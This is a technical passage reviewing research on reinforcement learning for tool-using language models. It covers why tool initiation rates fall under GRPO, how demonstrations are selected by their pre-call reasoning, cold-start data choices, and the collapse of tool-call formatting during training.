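The first term favours right answers. The second keeps the new distribution close to the current one, rather than to an older reference policy, and it is stricter for shorter steps. The solution multiplies the probability of every correct trajectory by $e^h$, leaves the incorrect ones alone and rescales everything to add up to one. As the steps shrink, this becomes

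$$\frac{dp(\tau,t)}{dt} = \big(R(\tau)-A(t)\big)\,p(\tau,t),$$

where $A$ is the average accuracy. Correct trajectories grow at the rate $1-A$ and incorrect ones shrink at the rate $A$. Nothing in the equation depends on whether a trajectory used a tool.

The effect on tool use comes from adding up the tool-using trajectories. Let $I$ be their total probability, which is the initiation rate, let $C$ be their accuracy, and let $D$ be the accuracy of the direct answers. Summing the equation over tool-using trajectories gives $dI/dt = I(C-A)$. The overall accuracy is $A = IC + (1-I)D$, so $C-A = (1-I)(C-D)$ and therefore

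$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D).$$

As in the previous section, tool use grows only while $C$ is above $D$. But here both accuracies rise during training, each following an equation of the form $dC/dt = C(1-C)$. A model can therefore get better at using its tools while using them less.

This also puts a limit on the decline. After time $t$, every correct trajectory has gained a factor of $e^t$ relative to every incorrect one. Hu and colleagues publish the resulting formulas for accuracy, and the same reasoning gives the initiation rate:

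$$I(t) = I_0\,\frac{1-C_0+C_0e^t}{1-A_0+A_0e^t}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{I_0C_0}{A_0}.$$

The subscript 0 marks values at the start of RL. The limit is the share of correct rollouts that used a tool at the start of RL.

Suppose the model uses a tool in half its rollouts, with $C_0=0.3$ and $D_0=0.6$. Out of 100 rollouts, 50 use a tool and 15 of those are right, while 30 of the 50 direct answers are right. Training eventually removes the 55 wrong rollouts, and 15 of the remaining 45 use a tool, so the initiation rate falls from a half to a third. The rate stops falling there because both kinds of rollout are then always right and earn the same reward.

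The equations also imply that a model that starts RL with higher accuracy than another stays ahead after the same amount of training. The final accuracies in *PRIOR* keep the original order, but the gap between Low and High shrank from 16 points to 1.4. In the simplified model, the training that raised Low from 59.3% to 67.7% would have raised High from 43.5% to only about 52%.

### Checking the limit against the three models

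The figures published by Hu and colleagues allow a rough test of the formula for tool use. They don't make this comparison themselves, so the predictions below are this report's own calculations. Tool-off accuracy at the start of RL stands in for $D_0$, and the accuracy with tools, $C_0$, follows from the overall accuracy and the initiation rate. For High, $0.4345 = 0.506\,C_0 + 0.494\times 0.6352$, so $C_0$ is about 24%.

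| Model | Initiation at start | Estimated accuracy with tools | Predicted limit | Predicted at the accuracy reached | Observed after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 67.7 | 59 | 68 | 68 | 75.0 |
| Medium | 58.5 | 37 | 46 | 54 | 20.8 |
| High | 50.6 | 24 | 28 | 41 | 5.4 |

The formula correctly predicts that Medium and High will use tools less and that High will end lowest, but it greatly understates both declines. For Low it predicts almost no change, whereas tool use rose by seven points. Using the limit also favors the formula, because the limit assumes that training continues until every answer is right. Accuracy reached about 67%, and at that level the formula predicts tool use of 54% for Medium and 41% for High.

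Tool-off accuracy only approximates $D_0$, which is the accuracy of the rollouts in which the model had tools available but chose not to call them. If the model used tools mainly on harder questions, $D_0$ would be higher than the tool-off figure, $C_0$ would be lower, and the predicted decline would be steeper. But for this alone to lower High's limit to 5.4%, direct answers would have to be right 83% of the time and tool-using rollouts less than 5% of the time. Medium would need about 90% and 17%. The two models' tool-off accuracies were 64% and 62%, so their choice of which questions to use tools on would have to make an implausibly large difference.

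The 64-update run mentioned earlier, which extended High's training and ended with almost no tool use, is stronger evidence against the predicted floor. The initiation rate fell to 12.34% by the eighth update and 2.11% by the thirty-second, with no sign of levelling off near 28%.

### Why the declines were steeper

One possible reason is that the formula describes a single question, while the table averages over thousands. For example, a model might use a tool half the time on each of two questions. On the first, it is right 60% of the time with the tool and 80% without. On the second, it is never right with the tool and right 40% of the time without. Its average accuracy is 30% with the tool and 60% without, as in the earlier example, so the formula would give a limit of 33%. But applying the formula to each question separately gives limits of 43% and 0%, which average 21%.

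Averaging can also have the opposite effect. If accuracy were 20% with the tool and 100% without it on the first question, and 40% with it and 20% without it on the second, the overall averages would not change, but the true limit would be 42%. Determining which case applies would require accuracies for each question, but Hu and colleagues report totals and averages by benchmark.

If a model can tell which questions need a tool, its overall rate of tool use will also depend on the mix of questions. *Select and Improve* (2026) shows this effect with two styles of reasoning on an artificial arithmetic task with two types of problem. RL taught the models to match the style to the problem. When 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the training problems were evaluation problems, which suit forward reasoning, the models ended up using forward reasoning at close to the same rate. Similarly, tool use may decline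 during RL partly because few of the training questions need a tool. That part of the decline would be a sensible adjustment, but it would look the same as abandonment in the overall rate.

The formula also treats the probability of each trajectory as a separate quantity, while a neural network computes all of them with the same weights. An update that makes a bad zoom less likely on one question can discourage zooming on others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give a way to measure this. Let $U_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of trajectory $i$, meaning the direction in which the weights would have to move to make it more likely. After a small update on trajectory $j$ with advantage $A_j$ and learning rate $\eta$,

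$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i) \approx \eta\,A_j\,U_i^{\top}U_j.$$

If the product $U_i^{\top}U_j$ is positive, discouraging $j$ also discourages $i$. On mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found much more positive products between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different ones. They compared solutions to the same problem and didn't study tools, so extending this link to tool calls on different questions is an extrapolation.

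A small simulated world gives more direct evidence that effects spread between tasks. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), an agent has to learn to switch tools when its usual one fails to clear an obstacle. The simulation's 39 rules linking obstacles to tools all have the same structure. The paper's explanation is that success on any rule strengthens a mechanism they all share, so the new behaviour appears across the rules together once enough groups contain a success. Failed tool calls could have effects that spread in the same way. In High's case, a general reluctance to call tools would then develop from many separate questions, including some on which a tool would have helped.

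Shared weights can also prolong the pressure against tool use. In the simplified model, the decline slows because every wrong trajectory eventually disappears. A real network can't answer every question, and its accuracy levels off well below 100%. After RL, Medium's tool-using rollouts were right about 57% of the time, against 71% with tools turned off, which again stands in for the accuracy of direct answers. The gap had narrowed but not closed, so further training would still have favoured answering directly. If such a gap never closes, nothing in the equation for $I$ stops it from falling towards zero.

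RL can also eliminate alternatives when no tools are involved. *Echo Chamber* (2025) describes models pretrained on several mathematics datasets, each with its own answer format. During RL, the models quickly settled on one format and suppressed the others. Under the simplified model, each format would have survived in proportion to its initially correct answers. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the other formats at a similar final accuracy, but Huang and colleagues argue that a large enough difference in reward between strategies overcomes any fixed penalty.

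Another difference between the formula and GRPO is the unit they count. The formula counts trajectories, but GRPO adjusts tokens, and a rollout with many tool calls has many tool-call tokens to adjust. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses a version of GRPO that averages rewards over turns, where a turn is one stretch of the model's own output. Adding up the credit on all the tokens that form tool calls gives

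$$\text{tool credit} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\big(\bar m^{+}-\bar m^{-}\big).$$

$M$ is the number of turns in the group, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across turns. The last two symbols are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect rollouts. The total is negative if incorrect rollouts average more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones, even if most rollouts are correct.

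Suppose a correct rollout has two turns and 40 tool-call tokens, and an incorrect one has five turns and 160. The average reward per turn is 2/7, so the advantages before scaling are +5/7 and −2/7. The tool-call tokens receive about 29 units of positive credit and 46 of negative credit. Both rollouts used a tool, so the formula for $I$ would predict no change, yet the update discourages tool calls on balance. Failed calls make this imbalance more likely, because models tend to retry after an error, which adds more negatively credited calls to incorrect rollouts.

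This could have hurt High in particular, since it was taught to make long series of calls. But Hu and colleagues don't compare the number of tool tokens in right and wrong rollouts, so there is no way to check. Negative credit also doesn't always make a model stop using its tool. In the main example of *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, a three-billion-parameter model kept calling its tool at a fairly steady rate, but a falling share of the calls ran successfully.

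GRPO's bias towards short correct answers may also lead models to drop tools, but tool use can fall even when this bias is largely removed, as it was in *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026). They took Mini-o3, which had already learned to zoom through fine-tuning and RL, and trained it further on 1,200 questions about the positions of objects in space. Their loss weighted tokens equally, and rollouts that ran out of turns did not count as failures. Tool use still fell from about 20% to 2% within 80 updates, while accuracy rose to 59.2%.

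Kim and colleagues also trained a model that could never zoom, and it reached 58.1%. They conclude that early zooming helped the model learn, even though the finished model hardly used it. The difference of 1.1 points is weak evidence for this, since results in *PRIOR* varied by about that much when only the random seed changed. A second comparison, in which the team added a bonus for varied output, is more convincing. The model with access to the tool reached 62.9%, although its tool use still fell to 3%, while the model without the tool reached only 57.8%. Learning tool use from demonstrations may therefore help a model even if RL later drops it.

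The mathematical idealisation is a less likely cause. The equation for $p$ is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives dynamics of the same type for GRPO when the reward contains no errors. Ordinary gradient ascent doesn't follow that equation exactly, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows for a weighted mixture of policies. For a simple choice between using a tool and answering directly, it multiplies the rate of change by a further $I(1-I)$, which is about 0.05 when the model uses a tool in 5% of rollouts. The correction would therefore slow the last part of the decline rather than speed it up.

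### Reasoning before the call

Hu and colleagues propose that High started RL with such unhelpful tool use because its demonstrations contained too little pre-call reasoning, the text a model writes immediately before each tool call. The three sets had similar numbers of tokens, so demonstrations with more calls had less room to explain each call. Pre-call reasoning averaged 623 tokens per call in Low, 302 in Medium and 161 in High. The difference was larger for code, with 991 tokens in Low and 134 in High.

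An example from ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, shows how reasoning before a tool call can help. The question required a share of total revenue for 2024. The model trained on High took the revenue from 4G services, 540, as the total, so its code ran correctly but used the wrong denominator. A model trained on demonstrations with longer pre-call reasoning first added up the revenue from all four network generations, got 815, and then used Python to calculate the correct share of 92.02%.

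The rollouts that still used tools at the end of RL offer some further support. In High, the average reasoning before the first call grew from 266 to 385 tokens during training, and in Medium from 306 to 391. High's increase appears for zoom and code separately, so a shift between the tools doesn't explain it. However, the model may have ended up using tools on different questions, and harder questions could call for longer reasoning.

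The Low and High sets also differ in more than pre-call reasoning. Counting image tokens, tool outputs make up 19% of the Low demonstrations and 59% of the High ones. The reasoning after the last call and the final answer together make up 24% of Low and 5% of High, so High also gave the model much less practice at turning what it had found into an answer. The depth experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

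### Choosing demonstrations by their reasoning

Hu and colleagues tested the idea more directly by selecting demonstrations from within High. They ranked the tool-using trajectories by the average amount of reasoning before each call, separately for zoom and code, and kept the top of each list along with some of the direct answers. The LF25 set has 320 trajectories and about a quarter of High's trained tokens, and LF50 has 720 and about half. They repeated LF25 four times and LF50 twice during fine-tuning, so that each model saw about as many tokens as High had. They kept the RL stage the same.

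| Demonstrations | How the team chose them | Tool-on accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|
| High | All 2,000 | 66.24 |
| LF50 | Longest average pre-call reasoning, half the tokens | 67.92 |
| LF25 | Longest average pre-call reasoning, a quarter of the tokens | 69.75 |
| Random25 | At random, with LF25's mix of tools | 66.67 |
| Matched-Random25 | At random, with LF25's mix of sources, tools, numbers of calls and lengths | 68.39 |
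| Total-Reasoning25 | Most reasoning in the whole trajectory | 65.15 |
| LF50-Truncated | LF50 with about half the pre-call reasoning deleted | 65.85 |

Random25 finished only 0.4 points above High, so repeating a small set was not enough. LF25 finished 3.1 points above Random25, but ranking by pre-call reasoning also changes the mix of demonstrations (one source of zoom examples shrank from 15% of High to 2% of LF25). Matched-Random25, which copied that mix without looking at pre-call reasoning, recovered 1.7 of the 3.1 points, leaving 1.4 for the reasoning itself.

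The 1.4-point gap between LF25 and Matched-Random25 could partly be luck, because the team didn't include Matched-Random25 when it repeated the main comparison with three random seeds. In those runs, LF25 averaged 69.58 and High 67.47, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08. LF25 led with every seed, but its average lead was 2.1 points, compared with 3.5 in the table.

Long demonstrations aren't necessarily good ones. Selecting trajectories by their total reasoning, as in Total-Reasoning25, gave a worse result than using all of High. A trajectory can accumulate a lot of reasoning by making many calls with a brief remark before each.

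The truncation test changes only the text before each call, keeping the questions, calls and outputs the same. The team kept the opening sentences and the last one, and deleted the middle. Accuracy fell by two points, even though they trained for twice as many passes to make up for the lost tokens. This is the most direct evidence that the content of the reasoning matters. But the deletion made the reasoning incoherent as well as shorter, and the extra passes repeated everything else in the demonstrations twice as often. A test with well-written short reasoning would better measure the effect of length.

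LF25 outperforms High only when tools are available. Without them, High scores 68.90 and LF25 scores 68.57. Making tools available lowers High's accuracy by 2.66 points and raises LF25's by 1.18, and the direction of each change is the same on all five benchmarks. A judge model also rated LF25 higher on choosing suitable calls and using the results of code.

For High, a drop of 2.66 points is a net loss of about 171 questions, but it called a tool on only about 346. Either around half of those calls turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the tool instructions in the prompt also disrupted some answers given without a tool call. Ma and colleagues count this second kind of error separately. It occurs when a model answers a question correctly without access to tools, but incorrectly when it has access and doesn't call one.

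Length is still only a rough measure of good reasoning. Low's demonstrations have more than twice as much reasoning before each call as LF25's (623 tokens against 263), yet Low finished two points lower. The ranking may identify the better explanations among demonstrations with many calls without establishing how long an explanation should be. The experiment also doesn't show that demonstrations with many calls are bad in general. *ASTER*, which describes another tool-using system, reports that such demonstrations gave RL a good start.

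The evidence for the filtering method is also broader than the evidence on depth. When Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison between High and LF25, LF25 led by 1.7 points on a second model, Qwen3.5-4B, and by 3.2 points with 64 RL updates instead of 32. They compared Low, Medium and High on only one base model, with 32 updates.

The longer run matters for retention as well as accuracy, because after 32 updates both models looked as if they had abandoned their tools. LF25's tool use also fell sharply at first, from 58.48% to 2.89% after 16 updates, and was only 5.20% after 32. By 64 updates it had risen to 19.10%, while High's had almost disappeared. This agrees with the sign rule, because at 32 updates tools were helping LF25 and hurting High.

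## Which demonstrations prepare a model for reinforcement learning

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* that the checkpoint with the highest accuracy after fine-tuning can be the wrong one to choose for RL. They fine-tuned models with a range of loss functions, gave them identical RL and compared the rankings before and after. The tasks were logic puzzles that a program can generate and check, and the demonstrations were about 100,000 correct solutions by Qwen3-8B.

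RL changed the rankings considerably. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored best after fine-tuning with a loss called TopLogP, which trains only on tokens to which the model already assigns fairly high probability. After RL, the TopLogP version scored worst, below even the version trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

This is consistent with the simplified model in the previous section, because that model's result that a model that starts ahead stays ahead applies to one question at a time. Suppose checkpoint X always answers half the questions correctly and always fails the other half, while checkpoint Y gets every question right 45% of the time. X starts ahead, with 50% accuracy to Y's 45%, but RL can't improve it because its rollouts of any one question are all right or all wrong. RL can improve Y on every question, and under the same equations Y's accuracy reaches 86% by time $t=2$.

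Two measures help distinguish such checkpoints. Average@k is the mean accuracy over $k$ attempts at each question, and pass@k is the share of questions with at least one success in $k$ attempts. X scores 50% on both, while Y has an average@32 of 45% and a pass@32 of nearly 100%. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes RL as converting pass@k into average@k, so the gap between them limits how much RL can add. But the gap is only a rough guide, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ranked their checkpoints by pass@k with a large $k$, and RL did not always preserve that order either.

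### Demonstrations the model would not follow by itself

Zhang, Xu and colleagues blame a mismatch between the model that wrote the demonstrations (the teacher) and the model that learns from them (the student). Suppose the teacher usually follows step A with B and then C, which leads to a right answer. Fine-tuning makes the student more likely to write A. But during RL the student continues from its own text, and if it rarely follows A with B and C, it has learned to start a solution that it usually can't finish.

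Their method, PEAR, keeps the usual loss but multiplies it at each token by a weight:

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_\beta$ is the teacher, $T$ is the length of the demonstration and $\gamma$ is a discount of 0.999. The product covers only the tokens after position $t$, so a token counts for more if the student would plausibly continue as the teacher did. If tokens B and C follow A, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 while the student gives them 0.3 and 0.2, the product is 0.06/0.72 and A gets about a twelfth of its normal weight. In practice the team keeps each ratio between about 0.92 and 1.35, which would leave A with 85% of its weight, so a weight gets very small only when the student gives low probabilities to many of the later tokens.

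After identical RL on mathematics problems, three of the four models in the main comparison scored four to six points higher with PEAR than with ordinary fine-tuning. The fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek, scored 39% with PEAR, compared with 14% with ordinary fine-tuning. That model scored only 1% on the 2024 AIME after ordinary fine-tuning and RL, so the large gain may mostly reflect how badly the ordinary method worked on this model.

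Results from a simpler weighting support the explanation. When the team weighted each token by its own ratio and ignored the tokens after it, three of four Qwen3 models did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, whereas PEAR improved all four.

None of these experiments involved tools. A cold start for tool use often has to teach calls that the student would hardly ever write. PEAR would reduce the weight of the text leading up to those calls, which could make the demonstrations less effective at teaching them.

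### When the rollouts are too alike

Fine-tuning can also limit RL by making the model's attempts too similar. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its choices. For options with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, it is

$$H=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{1}{p_i},$$

which is zero when the model always makes the same choice.

Suppose a model begins each solution either by writing a program or by reasoning in text. If it does each half the time, the entropy of that choice is 0.69, and a group of eight rollouts contains both approaches 99% of the time. If it writes a program 98% of the time, the entropy is 0.10, and all eight rollouts take the same approach 85% of the time. If the approach also determines whether the answer is right, those eight rollouts get the same reward, so under GRPO the model learns nothing from them about the other approach, even if it would have worked better.

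*E3-TIR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of stagnation in tool-using models. Its fine-tuned models started RL with high scores but needed time to adapt from the demonstrations to their own rollouts. Later the models' entropy collapsed and progress stalled. Models trained by RL without a cold start instead took a long time to learn to write valid code and often came to rely too heavily on tools.

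The stagnation seems to have done limited harm. The two-stage models still finished about a point ahead of models trained with RL alone, averaged over ten benchmarks of mathematics and factual questions.

| Model | Fine-tuning only | RL without a cold start | Fine-tuning, then RL | E3-TIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.9 | 43.2 | 44.2 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 | 52.2 |
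| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 47.8 |

Guo and colleagues used demonstrations as starting points for exploration (results in the last column). They found the places in an expert trajectory where the current model's entropy was highest and let the model continue from there. These guided rollouts varied more in reward than rollouts that branched from the model's own text, so RL had larger reward differences to learn from. Once the model's best independent attempt at a question scored as well as its best guided one, the team dropped the guided rollouts for that question.

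*E3-TIR* also blocks the part of the update that would make a good expert opening less likely when the model continues badly from it. Ordinary GRPO penalises the opening along with the continuation, just as it penalised the good crop in rollout D of the collar example. The method used less than a tenth of the synthetic data and scored two to two and a half points higher than the two-stage models.

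Low entropy can also come from the RL settings rather than the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with different RL settings. With the standard clipping limit, which lets a token's probability rise to 1.2 times its old value, entropy collapsed early, and the model peaked at 54.7% on the 2024 AIME and 40.9% on the 2025 AIME. When they raised the limit to 1.28 and penalised overlong answers, it reached 70.9% and 68.1%. Raising the limit further, to 1.35, made this model learn less well.

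It remains unclear how much fine-tuning is too much. Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*, trained models to analyse spreadsheets and databases by writing code. They observed that a model needs enough imitation to absorb the expert's knowledge, but that too much makes its exploration rigid during RL. After initial fine-tuning on 11,707 trajectories, they kept a supervised loss running alongside RL and gradually reduced its weight. They report that this loss can either stabilise or destabilise RL.

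Qiao and colleagues also found that RL narrows the gap between different base models but rarely reverses their ranking. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did see reversals, but between checkpoints of the same base model, so the two findings are compatible.

### Stitched and end-to-end traces

Demonstrations also differ in how they are made. Yu and colleagues call traces like those in *ReTool*, which began as text solutions, "stitched". They compared these with "real" trajectories, in which a model solves the problem from start to finish with the tool available. They fine-tuned two models on each kind and tested them on the AIME before any RL.

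| Model | Traces | 2024 average@32 | 2024 pass@32 | 2025 average@32 | 2025 pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stitched | 6.77 | 42.11 | 5.21 | 25.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | End-to-end | 17.91 | 57.57 | 18.24 | 48.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Stitched | 4.38 | 35.15 | 3.65 | 22.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | End-to-end | 33.23 | 75.66 | 29.79 | 72.88 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to what stitched traces leave out. In a stitched trace, the solution existed before anyone added code, so the call's result never determined the next step. The trace shows the student how to write a call but not why one was needed. End-to-end traces include the analysis before a call, checks on intermediate results, and changes of plan after a failed attempt.

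These scores were measured before RL, so they can mislead. The pass@32 figures are more encouraging than the averages, because they show that the end-to-end models could solve many more problems in at least one of 32 attempts. But the stitched results are surprisingly poor. Qwen3-4B scored 16.3% on the 2025 AIME with tools before any fine-tuning and did much worse after training on the stitched traces, whereas Feng and colleagues' larger model improved after training on traces of this kind. Qwen3-4B's smaller size, or a poor fit between the model and the traces, may explain part of the difference.

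Even the end-to-end traces didn't make the tool worthwhile at first. After fine-tuning on them, Qwen3-4B scored 29.8% on the 2025 AIME, while the original model scored 47.4% without tools. The team's final model reached 70.0% after RL, but the reward included a small bonus for each tool call, up to a cap, so the result doesn't show whether the demonstrations alone would have kept the model using its tool.

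*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) uses synthetic plans to get research agents to explore their tools more widely. Another model writes the thoughts in the training traces. At each step, it is given the trajectory so far and the next action, which it must justify without changing. In *WebSailor*, the model that wrote the thoughts was also given the action's result. Hiding the result, as *SynPlanResearch-R1* does, keeps the thoughts from using information the agent wouldn't have had yet. But the action is still chosen before the thought is written, so if the action is a pointless search, the model has to invent a reason for it.

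### Traces with many calls

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ASTER*, argue that the number of tool calls in the demonstrations matters most. They want to prevent what they call interaction collapse, in which a model gives up multi-turn tool use and instead reasons at length in text, then runs a trivial program to check the answer. This is related to tool abandonment, but the tool initiation rate does not always reveal it, because a rollout with one superficial check still counts as using the tool.

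The team started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which is already trained to reason at length in text, and compared five ways of preparing it for RL in which it solves math problems using a Python tool.

| Starting point | Demonstrations | Tool use during RL |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | None | Stayed minimal |
| ZeroForceTool | None, but a right answer earned a reward only if the model had used a tool | Rose at first, then often fell back to shallow checks |
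| ReTool | Stitched traces, mostly one or two calls | Rose, then fell to a low level |
| DemyAgent | End-to-end traces from Yu and colleagues, mostly one or two calls | Reached about four calls |
| ASTER | 45,000 end-to-end traces, about 4,000 of them with at least nine calls | Stayed high |

The ASTER start also gave the highest accuracy throughout RL. For this model, the ReTool and DemyAgent cold starts, which used short traces, did no better than Zero, which had no cold start. Forcing the model to call its tool didn't help much either, because a shallow check satisfied the requirement.

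Yu and colleagues found that the same base model stopped using its tool entirely under direct RL, even with the bonus for calls. The model rarely called the tool at first, so it had few chances to earn the bonus.

This five-way comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of calls, because the ASTER set is much larger than DemyAgent's 3,000 traces and came from a different teacher model. ASTER also kept only trajectories in which every program ran without an error, so its success is some evidence against the idea that demonstrations must show recovery from crashed code.

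A second experiment is more informative because all the traces came from the same collection. The team fine-tuned models on traces with at most one call (22,000 traces), at most five (37,000), at least nine (4,000), or the full set of 45,000. After the same RL training, the model fine-tuned on traces with at least nine calls was the most accurate on the 2025 AIME, followed by the full set, then at most five, then at most one. Entropy during RL was also higher after fine-tuning on traces with more calls.

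The smallest set therefore gave the best result, so its success can't be due to having more data. But a smaller set also means less fine-tuning. If the team made six passes through each set, as in its standard setup, the model received about 190 updates on the 4,000 long traces and about 2,100 on the full set. Fewer updates might preserve entropy regardless of what the traces contain. That can't explain the whole ranking, because the full set involved the most updates and still did better than both sets of short traces. The number of calls probably matters, though its effect may be smaller than the comparison suggests.

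The fine-tuning recipe that led to the best scores after RL lowered scores before it. The 4B model scored 72.7% on the 2025 AIME before training, 54.6% after fine-tuning on long traces and 85.0% after RL. A 1.7B model went from 38.3% to 19.0% and then to 59.6%. Zhang, He and colleagues note that demonstrations centred on text reasoning give higher scores after fine-tuning but lower ones after RL. This is the same kind of reversal as with TopLogP, but in a model that uses tools.

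### Why long traces helped in *ASTER* and hurt in *PRIOR*

In *PRIOR*, the demonstrations with the most calls led to the steepest fall in tool use. The *PRIOR* and *ASTER* teams both found that models trained on longer series of calls kept making longer series during RL, but they disagree about whether such a model keeps choosing to use its tools at all.

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to their equal token budgets, which left the High set little room for reasoning before each call. Its demonstrations averaged 931 trained tokens each, and those with tools had about five calls. *ASTER* allowed up to 32,000 tokens per trajectory, which left far more room for such reasoning. But the paper doesn't report how much reasoning came before each call, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

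Some of the evidence also goes against the idea that reasoning before the call preserves tool use. The filtered LF25 set in *PRIOR* had more reasoning before each call than High and nearly as many calls, yet tool use still fell sharply before partly recovering. The five starting points in *ASTER* are harder to reconcile with this explanation. According to Zhang, He and colleagues, the ReTool traces largely preserve the original text reasoning, while traces from teachers specialised in code, such as DemyAgent's, often contain short, reactive thoughts. The ReTool starting point should therefore have done better than the DemyAgent one, but it was the DemyAgent one that kept making about four calls.

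The share of direct answers, those without tools, in the demonstrations may matter too. In *PRIOR*, direct answers made up a quarter of every set, and the fine-tuned High model used its tools in only half its rollouts. The long traces in *ASTER* all used the tool, so the fine-tuned model had no examples of direct answers. Under the earlier equation for tool use, a model that uses tools in 98% of rollouts would reduce its tool use about 13 times more slowly than one that uses them in half, given the same difference in accuracy.

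*PRIOR* also set much lower limits, allowing eight calls and 8,192 tokens per rollout, while *ASTER* allowed 50 calls and at least 16,000 tokens. High's tool-using rollouts averaged 5.6 calls after fine-tuning, so some may have hit a limit before reaching an answer, and RL would then have penalised the calls.

*ASTER* also compared two models, one trained with up to 50 calls per rollout and the other with up to 10. With 256 calls available at test time, the first scored 83.0% and the second 77.7%. With only two available, the first model's habit of making many calls became a handicap, and it scored 32.3% against the second's 51.5%.

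Finally, the tasks differ. After fine-tuning, giving High its tools cut its accuracy from 79.6% to 26.7% on V\*, which tests finding small details in photographs. On WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, accuracy stayed at about 55.5%. *ASTER* tested only mathematics, so it may have avoided the tasks on which long series of calls do the most damage. But High also lost 18 points on MathVista, another test of visual mathematics, so the subject matter can't be the whole explanation.

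## How tool calls lose their valid format during training

Optimisation can also diverge during RL, meaning that the updates grow too large, the reward crashes and the output stops making sense. In tool-using models, this often appears as format collapse, which is much easier to notice than unfaithful tool use because the model's calls don't run and its score falls towards zero. An unfaithful model can still make valid calls and keep its reward.

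### From a valid call to an empty one

*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on 300 questions from BFCL-V3. This version of the Berkeley leaderboard includes long conversations in which the model must call several tools to meet a series of requests. The reward was 1 if the model left the simulated system in the right state and made the required calls, and 0 otherwise.

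The models mark the structure of their output with control tokens, such as the tags that open and close a tool call and the token that ends their turn. Hao and colleagues sorted outputs into four states by how the models used these tokens.

| State | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Healthy tool call | An opening tag, a valid call with the function's name and arguments, a closing tag, then the end-of-turn token |
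| Healthy response | Ordinary text and the end-of-turn token, with no tool tags |
| Polluted | Text mixed with stray or incomplete tags, such as "The result is" followed by an opening tag and the end of the turn |
| Collapsed | An opening tag followed at once by the end-of-turn token, or the end-of-turn token alone |

The collapsed output in the paper's example is two tokens long. The model opens a tool call and ends its turn without naming a function.

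Under GRPO alone, the 1.5B model at first produced either clean calls or clean text. Fragments of tool tags then appeared inside ordinary replies, and eventually the model assigned most of its probability to the empty call. The reward dropped suddenly, while the KL divergence from the reference model spiked and stayed high.

The KL penalty was too weak to restore the model's tool-call format. Suppose the reference model ends its turn right after an opening tag with probability 0.001, and the trained model does so with probability 0.99. The estimator in *DeepSeek-R1* gives a divergence of about 5.9 at that token. Hao and colleagues gave the KL term a weight of 0.0001, so the penalty is about 0.0006, compared with a reward of 1 for a successful conversation. Once every rollout in a group fails, the reward doesn't help either, so a collapsed model gets almost no signal that would restore its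 format.

It is less clear how the collapse starts. Hao and colleagues attribute it to RL over-reinforcing control tokens, but their evidence is a count of output types over training, which shows the order of events but not the cause. One plausible contributing factor is that the same few control tokens appear in nearly every rollout, while function names and arguments vary between questions, so small updates from many questions add up on the control tokens.

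### Collapse after a cold start

The team also tried fine-tuning before RL and several ways of adding supervision during RL. The table shows average scores across four categories of BFCL-V3 conversations at the end of training. ToolACE is a separate collection of tool-use examples.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 12.50 |
| Fine-tuning on BFCL | 16.75 | 20.00 |
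| RL alone | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| Fine-tuning on BFCL, then RL | 17.25 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning on ToolACE, then RL | 17.25 | 0.00 |
| RL with expert rollouts | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| RL with hints | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| RL interleaved with fine-tuning on failed questions | 20.00 | 23.25 |
| The same, plus reflections on errors | 25.75 | 19.50 |

For the 1.5B model, a cold start prevented the collapse, but the paper's numbers are inconsistent about how much RL then added. The printed category scores for fine-tuning alone are 15, 4, 6 and 7, which average 8, while the stated average is 16.75. The gains printed beside them imply scores of 19, 19, 17 and 12, which do average 16.75. The implied scores are therefore probably right, and in that case RL added only half a point. A few of the printed gains for the 1.7B model are also off by a point or two, though its averages match its scores.

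The 1.7B model shows that a cold start doesn't guarantee stability. Fine-tuning raised its score from 12.5 to 20, but RL then lowered it to zero. These are scores at the final checkpoint, and the fine-tuned model had done well for part of the RL run before it collapsed. A team that saved checkpoints and stopped in time would have kept some of the gain.

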